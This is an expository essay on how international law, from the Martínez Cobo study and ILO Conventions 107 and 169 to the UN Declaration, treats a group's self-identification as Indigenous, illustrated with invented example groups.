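# Self-Identification as a Test of Indigenous Peoplehood, and Its Strategic Use

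## What a claim to be an Indigenous people is, and what it brings

Indigenous peoples are groups whose ancestors lived in a territory before the settlers or conquerors who came to dominate it, and who have kept a society of their own. They include the Inuit of the Arctic, the Maori of New Zealand, the Maya of Guatemala and the Saami of northern Europe. *Who are indigenous peoples?*, an undated United Nations fact sheet, gives an old estimate of more than 370 million people in 70 countries. A group that calls itself an Indigenous people claims both to be "a people" and to be "Indigenous". Lawyers and governments have argued over both words for decades.

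### A people and its right of self-determination

In international law, "a people" is a group that holds, as a group, the right of self-determination, which is the right to decide its own political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. All peoples have this right under Article 1 of the two International Covenants of 1966, the UN's general human rights treaties. The treaties don't list the peoples or set a test for recognising one.

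UNESCO brought experts to Paris in 1989 to work on the rights of peoples. Their *Final Report and Recommendations* (1990) describes a people, though they took care not to call the description a definition. Members of a people share some or all of these features: a historical tradition, ethnic identity, culture, language, religion or ideology, a territory, and an economic life. The group can be small, but it must be more than "a mere association of individuals", such as a chess federation. It must also have the will to count as a people, or the consciousness of being one, and possibly institutions to express that will. The description doesn't settle harder cases, because "some or all" could mean one shared feature or seven. Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the UN's Working Group on Indigenous Populations, observed in *Standard-Setting Activities* (1996) that the UN had never devised a reasonably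 precise definition of "peoples".

Self-determination began as a political principle and became a legal right as the colonial empires ended, when colonies used it to become states. Existing states have been nervous of it ever since, and Indigenous peoples obtained a more modest version in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 (reprinted in Department of Justice Canada 2020). Article 3 states the right, Article 4 expresses it as autonomy in "internal and local affairs", and Article 46 rules out any reading that would authorise the break-up of a state. *Indigenous Peoples*, Kingsbury's survey of the international law, calls this a relational understanding of self-determination. The right shapes the terms on which a people and a state live together, but does not by itself include a right to secede. Kingsbury adds that some Indigenous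 groups have considerable misgivings about this approach.

All this depends on whether a text says "people" or "peoples". "Indigenous people have rights" can mean only that Indigenous individuals have the same human rights as everyone else, while "Indigenous peoples have rights" means that the Cree, or the Lakota, hold rights as whole nations. Steven Newcomb of the Indigenous Law Institute writes that at the UN one letter "can mean a vast difference in political reality". *Battle over s may decide future First Nations*, published by the Canadian Indigenous news publisher AMMSA, reports that Canada's delegation pressed the UN to drop "Indigenous peoples" from the draft declaration before the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Canadian officials explained that self-determination would give First Nations "unqualified sovereignty". Two years later, a UN working group on the draft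 Indigenous declaration could not agree on which term to use. Daes records that its report used both, with a note that neither usage implied acceptance. The drafters of ILO Convention 169, a 1989 treaty on Indigenous and tribal peoples, had accepted the plural only together with a clause denying it any effect on rights under international law.

"Indigenous" has a narrower meaning in law than its Latin root, which distinguished people born in a place from those who had come from elsewhere. Under the root meaning, nearly everyone in most African and Asian states would qualify. The drafters of the UN Declaration left the term undefined, but Albert Barume, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, interprets it as a claim for redress. In *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (2025), he applies it to distinct peoples who lost their lands, and often much of their culture, through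 conquest, colonisation or the drawing of today's borders, and who still have their own institutions and intend to keep them. In Africa, these peoples are mostly hunter-gatherers and herders. Their farming neighbours are just as native to the continent but did not suffer the same treatment.

### The group question and the person question

Whether a group is an Indigenous people is a separate question from whether a particular person belongs to it. Kingsbury treats a group's self-identification, its own statement that it is an Indigenous people, as a fundamental consideration in settling its status, while membership is for the group to determine, within some limits. Other texts mix the two questions. The UN fact sheet's title refers to peoples, but the first criterion it lists is a person's self-identification as Indigenous and acceptance by the community, which is a test only of that person's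 membership.

Whether a group is an Indigenous people and whether a person belongs to that group are separate questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the Tarrin fished a river valley for centuries, that a colonial government took most of the valley from them, and that they still speak their language and choose their own elders. Daniel, who grew up in the capital, tells a university that he is Tarrin because of a family story about a great-grandmother. The elders look into his claim, find nobody who knows of her, and reject it. The Tarrin are an Indigenous people, but Daniel is not one of them. Upriver, forty families from the city bought some land in 1990, named themselves the River Nation, drew up a roll of members and announced that they were Indigenous. Ruth belongs to the River Nation, since her name is on the roll and every family accepts her as a member, but the group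 is not an Indigenous people.

Evidence that settles one question may be no help with the other. Group acceptance, meaning that the people a person claims to belong to recognize him or her as a member, nearly decides Daniel's case. It doesn't support Ruth's claim to be Indigenous, because the standing of the body that accepted her is itself in doubt.

### What the status brings

The possible gains are large, but what a people gets in practice depends heavily on where it lives, because the UN Declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. The Supreme Court of Belize drew on the Declaration in a Maya land case in 2007, stressing that Belize had voted for it. Africa's human rights commission and court have ruled in favour of the Endorois, the Ogiek and the Batwa, but Barume reports that none of the three rulings has yet taken effect.

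Indigenous peoples have, first, rights to land. Under Article 26 of the Declaration, they have a right to the lands and resources that they have traditionally owned, occupied or used, and under Article 28 a right to redress for what others took without their consent. In 2005, in a case that Kingsbury describes, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Paraguay to return land to the Yakye Axa, a small community that no longer lived there. The court also held that the present owners' productive use of such land was not in itself a reason to refuse to return it. A rancher who owns land under such a claim therefore has an obvious interest in arguing that the claimants are not an Indigenous people.

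A say over projects is nearly as valuable. Article 32 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples, in order to obtain their free and informed consent, before approving any project that affects their lands, including mines and dams. Indigenous groups read this as a right to refuse, while many states read it as a duty only to consult. The World Bank's 2005 policy required consultation that leads to broad community support. Kingsbury suspects that these positions often differ less in practice than the debate suggests, because power is so unequal and states so often break their own rules. But even the duty to consult has given communities leverage in national courts, especially in Latin America.

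Self-government covers a people's internal affairs and the means of funding them. Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adds the right to choose the members of their own institutions. Greenland's self-government is among the most extensive. Under a 2009 act, it can take over most of its domestic affairs, and its people may decide to seek independence.

Some states also reserve seats in their legislatures for Indigenous peoples. New Zealand created Maori seats in its Parliament in 1867. International law does not require this, though the Inter-American Court came close in 2005, when it ruled against Nicaragua for keeping Yatama, an Indigenous political association, out of elections. The court held that members of Indigenous communities must be able to take part in state bodies in proportion to their population and through their own forms of organisation.

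A claim to be an Indigenous people can also bring money. Article 39 contains a right of access to financial and technical assistance from states and through international cooperation, and the World Bank and other agencies now run development programmes specifically for Indigenous peoples. Kingsbury reports much debate over whether these programmes produce good results, but their budgets attract applicants either way.

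Last, the status gives a people's representatives access to UN meetings. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues meets every year in New York. States nominate eight of its members, and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations. More than 1,000 participants came to the 2026 session, according to the International Indian Treaty Council's *IITC Highlights Important Recommendations in the Draft Final Report*. A Voluntary Fund helps representatives attend UN meetings, according to a United Nations draft resolution of October 2025. Representatives can raise complaints at the Forum, but it cannot oblige a state to answer them.

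Who may use the platform is still disputed. A United Nations (2025) report summarises two Human Rights Council meetings on ways to give Indigenous peoples a larger part in the Council's work. The Coalition for the Human Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025), which speaks for Indigenous nations and human rights organisations in Canada, asked that any new accreditation go only to peoples as collectives, not to individuals, because only peoples hold the collective right to self-determination. Under that rule, a group would have to qualify as a people to be accredited. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported that General Assembly member states received a draft resolution in August 2026 encouraging further efforts to make Indigenous participation easier.

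Barume would object to calling any of this a prize. In his view, the Declaration creates no special rights. It restores to Indigenous peoples the ordinary human rights that others already enjoy, so a group that was never denied those rights has no claim to restoration. This is a persuasive account of what the rights are for, but groups still have reason to want Indigenous status, as Barume's own comparison with "local communities" shows. In many African and Asian countries, the land rights of such communities exist only under national law, and the state can override them for a nature reserve or a private investor, whereas the rights of an Indigenous people do not depend on national law. Minorities are also in a weaker position, since few governments accept that they have any right of self-determination. A village that could plausibly describe itself in more than one of these ways therefore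 has much to gain from calling itself Indigenous.

### Who judges, and how a judge can go wrong

Somebody has to decide whether a claim is good, and there are three candidates.

Barume defends self-identification partly as a remedy that returns control to groups whose identity officials had long decided for them. Its weakness is that a claimant can judge its own claim, as the case of the River Nation shows.

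Other Indigenous people can judge a claim, either by accepting a person as a member of their group (group acceptance) or by objecting to another group's claim to be an Indigenous people (peer challenge). The UN Working Group that Daes chaired used peer challenge. It had no formal definition of "indigenous", let people attend its annual sessions, and relied on Indigenous organisations to point out anyone who should not be there. Daes thought this had worked well on the whole, but the stakes were low, because an unfounded claim gained a place at a meeting and no rights to land.

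In outside verification, a body such as a state, a court or a development bank checks the claim. Barume wants state institutions, including courts, to deal with "pretenders", provided that legitimate Indigenous organisations take an active part. He denies that this gives states any right to define Indigenous peoples. Such a right would be worrying because the state is often the party that took the land.

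Choosing who judges a claim to be an Indigenous people raises an old puzzle about self-determination. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of letting the people decide seemed reasonable but was in fact ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the ...".

Whelan (1994), in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*, quotes the passage and illustrates it with two cases from the peace settlement after the First World War. In Schleswig, where Danes and Germans lived side by side, the inhabitants voted district by district and the new border followed the results. In Czechoslovakia, Germans were the majority in many border areas, but the peacemakers treated the Czechs as the people and the Germans as a minority, and the border areas went to the new state. In both cases, the choice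 of unit largely determined the outcome. Whelan argues that drawing the line is a political act, but that legal considerations can still govern it.

A group's self-identification risks the same circularity. If the River Nation votes to be a people, the vote has authority only if the voters were already a people. UNESCO's experts partly avoided this problem by making the will to be a people one condition among several. Most of the others were objective criteria, tests that do not depend on the claimant's own view. This breaks the circle but also gives new power to whoever applies the tests.

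Any of the three judges can make the mistake of false inclusion, which is granting the status to a claimant who does not qualify, or false exclusion, which is denying it to one who does. These terms make sense only if whether a claimant qualifies does not depend on the judge's decision. Under international law, it does not. In Barume's account, a state's recognition neither creates an Indigenous people nor gives it its rights, and a state's refusal does not take those rights away.

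A community forest scheme in Cameroon is an example of how wrong inclusion can harm Indigenous peoples. The country's national human rights institution told Barume that the scheme put Indigenous peoples and neighbouring local communities under the same protective rules. The neighbours were stronger and dominated the management of the forests, and the Indigenous peoples, whom the scheme was partly meant to protect, got no benefit from it. The evidence is one institution's report without figures, but it illustrates how a dominant group can take control of a protection that also covers it, without anyone needing to lie.

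The harm from false exclusion is less visible. Several African governments maintain that they have no Indigenous peoples, or that all their citizens are Indigenous, which has the same effect. Because hunter-gatherers and herders move about, outsiders treated the land they used as empty. Governments declared it state property or gave it to private owners, and stronger neighbours took some of it. Much of this happened before the modern status existed, so a refusal to recognise these peoples cannot have caused all of it. But the refusal now weakens the state's ability to protect them, and leaves them arguing for their land under the same national laws that treated it as unowned.

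## What the Martínez Cobo study and ILO Convention 169 ask of a claimant

Only two treaties deal specifically with Indigenous peoples, and each begins by stating whom it covers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted them in 1957 and 1989. Between the two, UN Special Rapporteur José Martínez Cobo wrote a long study of discrimination against Indigenous populations, which included his own definition. A group's view of itself played no part in the 1957 test, but it was a major criterion, though not the only one, in the 1989 treaty, Convention 169.

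### Convention 107

The ILO's *I.L.O. Convention 107, Recommendation 104, and Conclusions of the Meeting of Experts* reproduces the first treaty, of June 1957. Article 1 covers two groups within "tribal or semi-tribal populations". The first are people whose social and economic conditions are "at a less advanced stage" than those of the rest of the nation, and whose own customs or special laws at least partly govern their status. The second are people who descend from those living in the country at the time of conquest or colonisation, and who live more by the institutions "of that time" than by those of the nation. "Semi-tribal" meant groups that were losing their tribal characteristics but had not yet merged into the national community.

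An official could apply this test without speaking to anyone it covered. A group whose members took wage work and dealt with the national courts would live less and less by the institutions of the conquest era, and would eventually lose its status. The drafters wanted that outcome. The treaty made governments responsible for the "progressive integration" of these populations and allowed special protection only for as long as they needed it. Courts that sentenced their members had to consider their "degree of cultural development". Still, Article 11 recognised these populations' collective or individual ownership of the lands they traditionally occupied, and Article 2 ruled out force as a means of integration.

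Lee Swepston, the ILO official who later managed the revision of Convention 107, tells the treaty's history in a chapter of Dunbar-Ortiz, Dorough and colleagues (2015), *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in International Law*. Twenty-seven states ratified it, 14 of them in Latin America. In the 1970s the new Indigenous organisations attacked it as the embodiment of assimilation. Swepston at first advised his superiors to leave it alone, because a new negotiation might lose its existing protections. He writes that he regrets taking several years to change his mind. A meeting of experts in Geneva in September 1986 concluded that the treaty's integrationist approach was inadequate and "no longer reflects current thinking".

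### Martínez Cobo's two definitions

A UN sub-commission appointed Martínez Cobo in August 1971, and he first needed a rule for deciding which populations to study. His preliminary report of June 1972 gave a working definition, which Daes later reprinted. It sets four conditions:

- The group descends from people who lived in all or part of the country when others, of a different culture or ethnic origin, arrived.
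- The newcomers overcame those people by conquest, settlement or other means, and reduced them to a non-dominant or colonial condition.
- The descendants now live more by their own customs than by the institutions of the country.
- The state they live under mainly reflects the character of other, predominant groups.

The definition no longer includes the phrase "less advanced" or the comparison with the time of conquest. But it still defines a group from outside, because a group could meet all four conditions without having any opinion about what it was.

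The second condition left out remote groups that had never been conquered or colonised. Paragraph 45 of the same report includes them for three reasons. They descend from groups that were in the territory when others arrived. Their isolation has kept their ancestors' customs almost intact, and those customs resemble the ones that mark other Indigenous populations. They also live, even if only formally, under a state whose national and cultural characteristics are alien to them. Martínez Cobo therefore did not treat conquest as essential, and cared more that the group had been there earlier and now lived under somebody else's state. These isolated groups also pose a difficulty for any test that relies on self-identification, because a group with no outside contact cannot tell outsiders that it is Indigenous.

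People usually quote the later definition, from the conclusions printed as Martínez Cobo (1987), *Study of the Problem of Discrimination against Indigenous Populations*. By then he had information on 37 countries. None was African, because governments there denied having any distinct Indigenous populations, as several still do. He found that national definitions relied heavily on objective elements such as ancestry, culture and language, but that self-identification and acceptance were becoming more important. He also wondered whether any criteria are purely objective or purely subjective. His own list supports that doubt, because the language evidence it counts includes a group's "preferred" language, and a preference depends partly on how speakers see themselves.

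Martínez Cobo called the new definition "purely provisional". Paragraph 379 describes Indigenous communities, peoples and nations as having a historical continuity with the societies that developed on their territories before invasion and colonisation, and as groups that "consider themselves distinct" from the other sectors of society there. It also describes them as non-dominant today and determined to preserve their ancestral territories and ethnic identity and pass them on, as the basis of their continued existence as peoples.

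An outsider can check continuity and non-dominance, but the sense of being distinct and the determination to remain so can come only from the group, though its conduct may be evidence of both. This reliance on the group's own view is the main change from 1972. A group need not use the word "Indigenous" to meet the requirement, since a people that had never heard the word could still consider itself distinct from its neighbours.

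Paragraph 380 makes continuity fairly easy to show, because one factor is enough if it has lasted for an extended period up to the present. The factors are occupation of at least part of the ancestral lands, common ancestry with the original occupants, culture in general or in particular forms such as religion or dress, language, residence in certain regions, and "other relevant factors". The last item gives a sympathetic judge wide discretion, but it doesn't help the River Nation, because its families from the city have no earlier society on that land to be continuous with.

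Under paragraph 381 of the Martínez Cobo study, a person must identify as belonging to the Indigenous population, and the population must recognise and accept that person as a member. Daniel identifies as Tarrin but does not qualify, because the elders rejected his claim. Someone the elders would accept but who does not identify as Tarrin does not qualify either. Paragraph 382 reserves the decision on membership to the communities, "without external interference". An outside body that followed these paragraphs would ask what the community had decided and would not reconsider the decision.

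Martínez Cobo is less consistent about groups. Shortly before giving his definition, he writes that defining Indigenous peoples must be left to Indigenous communities themselves, who have the right to define "what and who is indigenous" and what and who is not. But this raises Jennings's puzzle, because someone must first decide which communities are Indigenous. Perhaps Martínez Cobo meant that established Indigenous peoples should together judge newcomers, a form of peer challenge, but he proposed no procedure for it. He did insist that "artificial, arbitrary or manipulatory definitions" must be rejected, so he saw that somebody might bend a definition for advantage, though in context he seems to have had governments in mind more than claimants.

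### Article 1 of Convention 169

The ILO's *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, 1989* (Convention 169) revised the 1957 treaty and, unlike Martínez Cobo's study, binds the states that ratify it. The first of Article 1's three paragraphs covers two kinds of peoples.

Paragraph 1(a) covers tribal peoples. Their social, cultural and economic conditions must distinguish them from other sections of the national community, and their own customs or traditions, or special laws, must regulate their status at least in part. The drafters kept the structure of the 1957 clause but replaced "less advanced" with a neutral word for difference. A tribal people need not show that its ancestors were there first. In Dunbar-Ortiz and colleagues, Swepston explains that the ILO had always looked at a group's social situation more than at its descent. The ILO's treaties therefore cover the Garifuna of Central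 America, descendants of escaped slaves who live much as their Amerindian neighbours do, and in some countries the Roma. Some Indigenous delegates, all from countries where claims depend on having been there first, found the word "tribal" demeaning. Swepston had heard no such complaint from Africa or Asia.

Paragraph 1(b) covers Indigenous peoples, who must descend from the populations that lived in the country, or in a region to which it belongs, at the time of conquest, colonisation or "the establishment of present state boundaries". They must also retain "some or all" of their own social, economic, cultural and political institutions. The reference to boundaries is new, and it helps groups in Africa and Asia that were not displaced by overseas settlers but were placed inside a state when its borders were drawn. The second condition is much easier to meet than its 1957 equivalent, because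 a people that has changed a great deal can still have kept one institution. The paragraph leaves out Martínez Cobo's requirement of non-dominance, so on its wording a group that forms the majority of a country could qualify.

A state cannot defeat such a claim by refusing to register the group, because paragraph 1(b) applies to peoples "irrespective of their legal status". The paragraph covers peoples "who are regarded as indigenous" because of their descent, but it does not specify who must regard them as such.

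Paragraph 2 makes self-identification as Indigenous or tribal "a fundamental criterion for determining the groups" to which the treaty applies. The word "a" makes it one criterion among several. If the drafters had written "the" instead, self-identification alone would be enough to bring a group under the treaty, and the tests in paragraph 1 would be unnecessary. Without the word "fundamental", an official might treat the group's view as the least important criterion and let the others outweigh it. An official who classifies a group without finding out how it sees itself has not applied Article 1 properly. But the article doesn't rank the criteria or provide for a conflict between them.

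The word "groups" is just as important, because paragraph 2 settles which collectives the treaty covers, not who belongs to them. Convention 107 applied to "members of" populations, whereas Convention 169 applies to peoples, who hold its central rights to land and consultation. Daniel cannot use paragraph 2 against the Tarrin elders, since his statement about himself does not determine which groups the treaty covers. If individual statements did determine this, enough newcomers could change a people's membership over its objections. Article 1 contains no test of personal membership, which leaves room for a people's own rules or for the two conditions in Martínez Cobo's paragraph 381.

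Under Article 1(3), the treaty's use of the word "peoples" has no implications for the rights "which may attach to the term under international law". A group that meets the criteria in Article 1 gets the rights in the treaty, but it can't cite the treaty as proof that it has the right of self-determination that the 1966 Covenants give to all peoples, though it may still have that right. The ILO's position, which Swepston still defends, was that it was not the body to decide what the term meant. Many Indigenous representatives thought that the paragraph undermined self-determination. Its wording is neutral, but governments had an obvious reason to want it, since it keeps groups from using the treaty to support a claim to self-determination.

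### The negotiations of 1988 and 1989

The ILO's annual conference drafted the treaty in June 1988 and June 1989. The 1988 drafting committee had 41 government members, 10 employers' members and 23 workers' members, with votes weighted so that the three blocs counted equally. Indigenous organisations were mostly observers. They could make one joint statement before each set of articles, and relied on the workers' members to propose amendments for them. Dalee Sambo Dorough, who attended for the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, an organisation of Inuit from four countries, describes the pace of the work in Dunbar-Ortiz and colleagues. The committee received 284 amendments to 35 provisions in 1988. It chose a Bolivian government delegate as its chair while another ILO committee was reviewing Bolivia's treatment of its Indigenous peoples under the earlier treaty.

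Governments' main objection was to the word "peoples". According to the ILO's account of the first round, in the United Nations' *Review of Developments Pertaining to the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (1988), a number of government delegates feared that using the word without qualification would lead to claims to secede. The committee could not agree and left "(peoples/populations)" in the draft. It also postponed the articles on land, including the choice between "lands" and "territories" and the protection against forced removal.

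Self-identification is not among the matters the ILO listed as unresolved in 1988, nor is it one of the two that Dorough considers most critical. This suggests that governments accepted it more easily, although some may have objected without making it a main dispute. One likely reason is that paragraph 2 required less of them than it seemed to, because paragraph 1 kept the objective tests. A state worried about secession also had more to fear from what "peoples" might imply than from how a group described itself.

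In 1989 a few delegates agreed on the word "peoples" and the land articles as a single package, in private and without even the ILO's secretariat present. Paragraph 3 was one of the concessions, and Swepston believes that without it the treaty would have kept "populations" or failed. Sharon Venne, speaking for the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs, told the conference: "We were silent observers as our rights were bartered and settled." According to Yupsanis (2012), in an article on the ILO's record on Indigenous rights, the conference adopted the treaty by 328 votes to one, with 49 abstentions. The Dutch employers' delegate cast the only vote against.

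A month later, some Indigenous delegates walked out of the UN Working Group on Indigenous Populations when the ILO presented the result. Swepston thought the anger unfair to the ILO, which had bent its rules further than ever before, but he conceded that the process is "inherently unfair" while states hold the power in international organisations. Indigenous groups thus had no vote of their own on a treaty that treats a group's view of itself as fundamental. This does not affect the treaty's legal force, but it helps explain why some Indigenous organisations in richer countries have campaigned against ratification.

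### Ratification and supervision

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries*, updated in June 2026, lists 24 states as parties to Convention 169. Fifteen are in Latin America and the Caribbean and six are in Europe. The other three are the Central African Republic, Nepal and Fiji, the only parties in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Germany was the latest to ratify, in 2021. Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States have not ratified it.

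Article 1 may still matter in those countries. Kingsbury thinks that the principle of group self-identification, which he finds in both Convention 169 and the UN Declaration, "may well reflect customary international law", which can bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject. His caution is sensible, because governments that deny having any Indigenous peoples are unlikely to agree that they are already bound.

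The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews states' reports on the treaties they have ratified, has dealt with this kind of denial mostly under the old treaty. That treaty still binds states that ratified it but not Convention 169, including India and Bangladesh. Both maintain that no part of their population is more Indigenous than any other. Swepston points out that they cannot deny having tribal populations, and India's constitution designates about 80 million people as tribal. The committee has asked several such states why they do not acknowledge the populations the treaty covers, and has urged them to consider ratifying Convention 169. Swepston describes its comments to Bangladesh in 2009 and to India in 2011 as detailed and quite severe.

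Convention 107 has no self-identification clause, so the committee had to rely on objective criteria when it challenged these denials. Objective tests can therefore protect against false exclusion too, at least when an independent body applies them. But the committee can only question, criticize and publicize, and a determined government can withstand that.

A dispute in Greenland tested the self-identification clause of Convention 169. In 1953 Denmark relocated the Inuit community of Uummannaq, near Thule in the far north-west, where the United States had built an air base. When Denmark ratified the convention in 1996, the governments of Denmark and Greenland declared that the country had only one Indigenous people, the Inuit of Greenland. The same year, representatives of the "Thule Tribe" sued in Copenhagen, claiming their own status under the convention. SIK, the Greenlandic trade union,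 complained to the ILO in 1999, according to an unsigned case note published by the legal database vLex.

The ILO committee that examined the complaint rejected the claim to a separate status. It found that social, cultural and economic conditions distinguished Greenlanders from the inhabitants of Denmark and the Faroe Islands, but did not distinguish Uummannaq from the rest of Greenland. It also read self-identification in paragraph 2 to mean identifying as Indigenous or tribal, which does not necessarily include feeling that one belongs to a different people from the country's other Indigenous inhabitants. The treaty covered the community's members as Greenlanders, but not as a separate people.

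The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples* on a visit to Denmark and Greenland (2023) finds the Danish declaration contrary to human rights standards that rely on collective self-identification as "the primary criterion". It also names three major Inuit groups in Greenland, including the Inughuit near Thule, who have their own language, Inuktun. "The primary criterion" is stronger than anything in Article 1, which makes self-identification "a fundamental" criterion. The ILO committee's reading of paragraph 2 is closer to the treaty, but its finding that nothing relevant set Uummannaq apart is harder to accept, given that the Inughuit have their own language.

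### One group under Article 1, three times

The Halvek are a hypothetical group of about 3,000 people in a mountain district. Their circumstances differ across the three versions below, but in each one their state has ratified Convention 169.

In the first version, the Halvek descend from herders who lived in the district before the present border divided it. They hold their pastures in common, and a council settles disputes by custom. They have never called themselves Indigenous or tribal. Some of the older members find the words insulting, and others remember that people who stood out used to lose their jobs. The Halvek meet every condition in paragraph 1(b) except, perhaps, being "regarded as indigenous", but they do not meet the self-identification criterion in paragraph 2. The treaty leaves their case open because "fundamental" could mean "necessary", which would exclude them, or "very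 important", in which case a strong showing on the other tests might bring them in.

The reasons for the Halvek's silence ought to matter. Daes noted that people in some countries had once felt shame or fear at identifying themselves as Indigenous, and silence caused by fear is poor evidence of what a group believes. A government that has never asked the Halvek whether they identify as Indigenous cannot fairly rely on their silence. If they have understood the question and freely said no, it would be odd to impose on them a status meant to give them more control over their own lives.

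In the second version, the Halvek are families from several cities who moved to the mountains in 1995, elected a council and declared themselves an Indigenous people. They don't descend from the district's earlier inhabitants, and they live under the same laws and customs as everyone else. The treaty does not cover them, however sincere they are. Paragraph 2 helps determine which groups fall within paragraph 1, but it doesn't create another category for groups that meet none of paragraph 1's conditions.

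Paragraph 1(a) does not require descent, so the group could later become a tribal people if its settlement lasted for generations, developed a distinct way of life and governed itself by its own customs, roughly as the Garifuna did. The treaty sets no minimum period. The same paragraph accepts special laws in place of customs, so a friendly government could satisfy half of the test by passing a statute, but the group's social, cultural and economic conditions would still have to be distinct.

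In the third version, the Halvek have the herders' history and institutions, and their council declares that they are an Indigenous people after a vote of all adult members. Article 1 covers them, so the government must consult them on measures that affect them and recognise their rights to the land they traditionally occupy. It can't escape these duties by leaving them off an official list or by insisting that all its citizens are equally Indigenous.

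Article 1 still leaves some disputes unresolved. If the northern Halvek declare themselves a separate people from the southern Halvek, the Greenland ruling suggests that the declaration alone will not be enough. If a rival council denies that the vote was valid, nothing in the article identifies who speaks for the group. If the Halvek claim a right of self-determination, paragraph 3 prevents them from using their status under the treaty as proof.

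## Why the UN Declaration does not define Indigenous peoples

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has no equivalent to Article 1 of Convention 169. Its 46 articles give rights to Indigenous peoples without defining the term, and none makes a group's self-identification a criterion. The first full draft contained a right to identify as Indigenous, but negotiators dropped that right in the winter of 2005–06. Later in 2006 the General Assembly postponed its decision on the Declaration, partly because some governments wanted to know whom it covered.

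### The open door in Geneva

The Declaration began in the UN Working Group on Indigenous Populations, a small body of experts that first met in Geneva in August 1982. UN human rights meetings normally heard only from governments, UN agencies and accredited organisations. Daes (1995), in *Criteria which might be applied when considering the concept of indigenous peoples*, recalls that the experts unanimously agreed at their first session to take information from unaccredited Indigenous organisations and groups as well, so even a village council with no standing at the UN could send someone to speak. Neither Daes, who later chaired the group, nor the chair before her ever stopped an Indigenous participant from speaking, and by 1994 the annual session drew 163 Indigenous organisations from 44 countries.

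The Working Group's experts did not check a group's claim to be Indigenous before it spoke. The only screening came from delegates of other Indigenous peoples, who could openly dispute a claim they doubted. In 1994 a few Indigenous representatives objected that some participants were not Indigenous, and at one point delegates challenged a group of South African Boers. Daes noted that a group's presence did not mean that the experts accepted it as Indigenous, so a challenge was more of a threat to the group's credibility than to its place in the meetings.

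Peer challenge takes little work, because nobody has to examine undisputed claims. Peers also have a reason to challenge impostors, who would use up speaking time and discredit the forum. And they may know things that an official in Geneva does not, such as whether a neighbouring group that claims to be a people existed ten years ago.

But the Working Group had no rules of evidence for a challenge and no procedure for deciding one. An objector might have been competing with the claimant for the same land. If nobody objected, the claim might have been convincing, or nobody from that region might have been present. Peer challenge also does little to prevent false exclusion, because a people that has never heard of the meeting, or can't afford the journey, makes no claim. Daes judged the method a success from her experience as chair, but did not report how many challenges there were or how they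 ended.

Relying on acceptance by other Indigenous peoples raises Jennings's puzzle again, because they can judge a newcomer only if somebody has already accepted them as Indigenous. The Working Group could avoid this problem in practice because hardly anyone disputed the status of the Inuit, the Saami or the Maori, so peoples like these could be the first to judge others. But they might have found it easiest to recognise groups with a history like their own, such as conquest by settlers from overseas.

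### Who wanted a definition

Whether to define Indigenous peoples mattered more by 1995, because the Working Group had finished a draft declaration and governments were about to negotiate it in a new working group of the UN Commission on Human Rights. The General Assembly had also proclaimed an International Decade of the World's Indigenous People, so UN agencies would have to make sure their special programmes reached Indigenous people. Several governments that regularly sent observers to Geneva maintained that their countries had no Indigenous people. Daes asked for a discussion of whether a definition was desirable, and set out the competing views in her working paper the following year.

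Bangladesh and India wanted a clear definition. Bangladesh's representative warned that a procedure based on self-identification could be self-defeating, and that confusing Indigenous peoples with other tribal groups and minorities would do the "true" Indigenous people a great disservice. The worry about false inclusion is reasonable, but both governments also deny that any part of their population is more Indigenous than the rest, so they had an interest in a definition that excluded their own tribal peoples.

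Some delegations wanted a definition that applied only where settlers from overseas had subjugated and dispossessed the original inhabitants, which mostly meant the Americas and Oceania. Daes replied that this drew an unjustified line between long-distance and short-distance aggression, and that nobody could say how far an invader must travel to count. She had more sympathy for African and Asian governments that found it odd to call only one of two ancient neighbouring peoples Indigenous. She proposed treating Indigenous peoples as native to their own ancestral territories within a state, not merely to the wider region.

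Some Indigenous representatives from Asia wanted a definition for the opposite reason. They thought it was urgent to have one before the new negotiations began, because it would stop governments from denying that Indigenous peoples existed in their countries. An Asian government and the people it refused to recognise could therefore both call for a definition while hoping for quite different wording, and which side the definition favoured would depend on who drafted it.

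Most Indigenous representatives opposed including a definition in the declaration. Daes (1997), in *Supplementary working paper on the concept of "indigenous peoples"*, reports that those at the 1996 session passed a joint resolution rejecting all attempts to define Indigenous peoples. Some feared that governments would use an explicit definition to keep certain peoples from benefiting from the declaration. Yet the same resolution endorsed Martínez Cobo's working definition as sufficient for identifying Indigenous peoples. The two positions are compatible if his definition is only a guide. If it were written into a legal text, a government's lawyers could search it for a phrase that a group fails to meet.

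Ribot Hatano, a member of the Working Group, was not satisfied with this.

He observed in 1992 that Indigenous organisations apparently opposed a definition for fear that it would leave some people out, yet repeatedly stated that there were about 300 million Indigenous people in the world. He asked how they had reached that figure without some criterion for telling Indigenous people from everyone else.

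José Bengoa, an alternate member, suggested separating the definition of peoples from the procedures through which they could exercise a right of self-identification. He thought the procedures should work in many cultures, let Indigenous peoples take part, and adapt to new situations. He considered self-identification an inalienable principle and was wary of requiring historical continuity, because states had forced many peoples off their lands and others now lived in cities.

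### Daes's four factors and her procedure

Daes did not write a definition either. She listed four factors that international organisations and legal experts had considered relevant:

- The group was there first, in the sense that it occupied and used a specific territory before others did.
- It voluntarily keeps up a distinct culture, which may include its language, social organisation, religion, way of making a living, laws and institutions.
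- It identifies itself as a distinct collectivity, and other groups or state authorities recognise it as one.
- It has experienced subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination, whether or not this continues.

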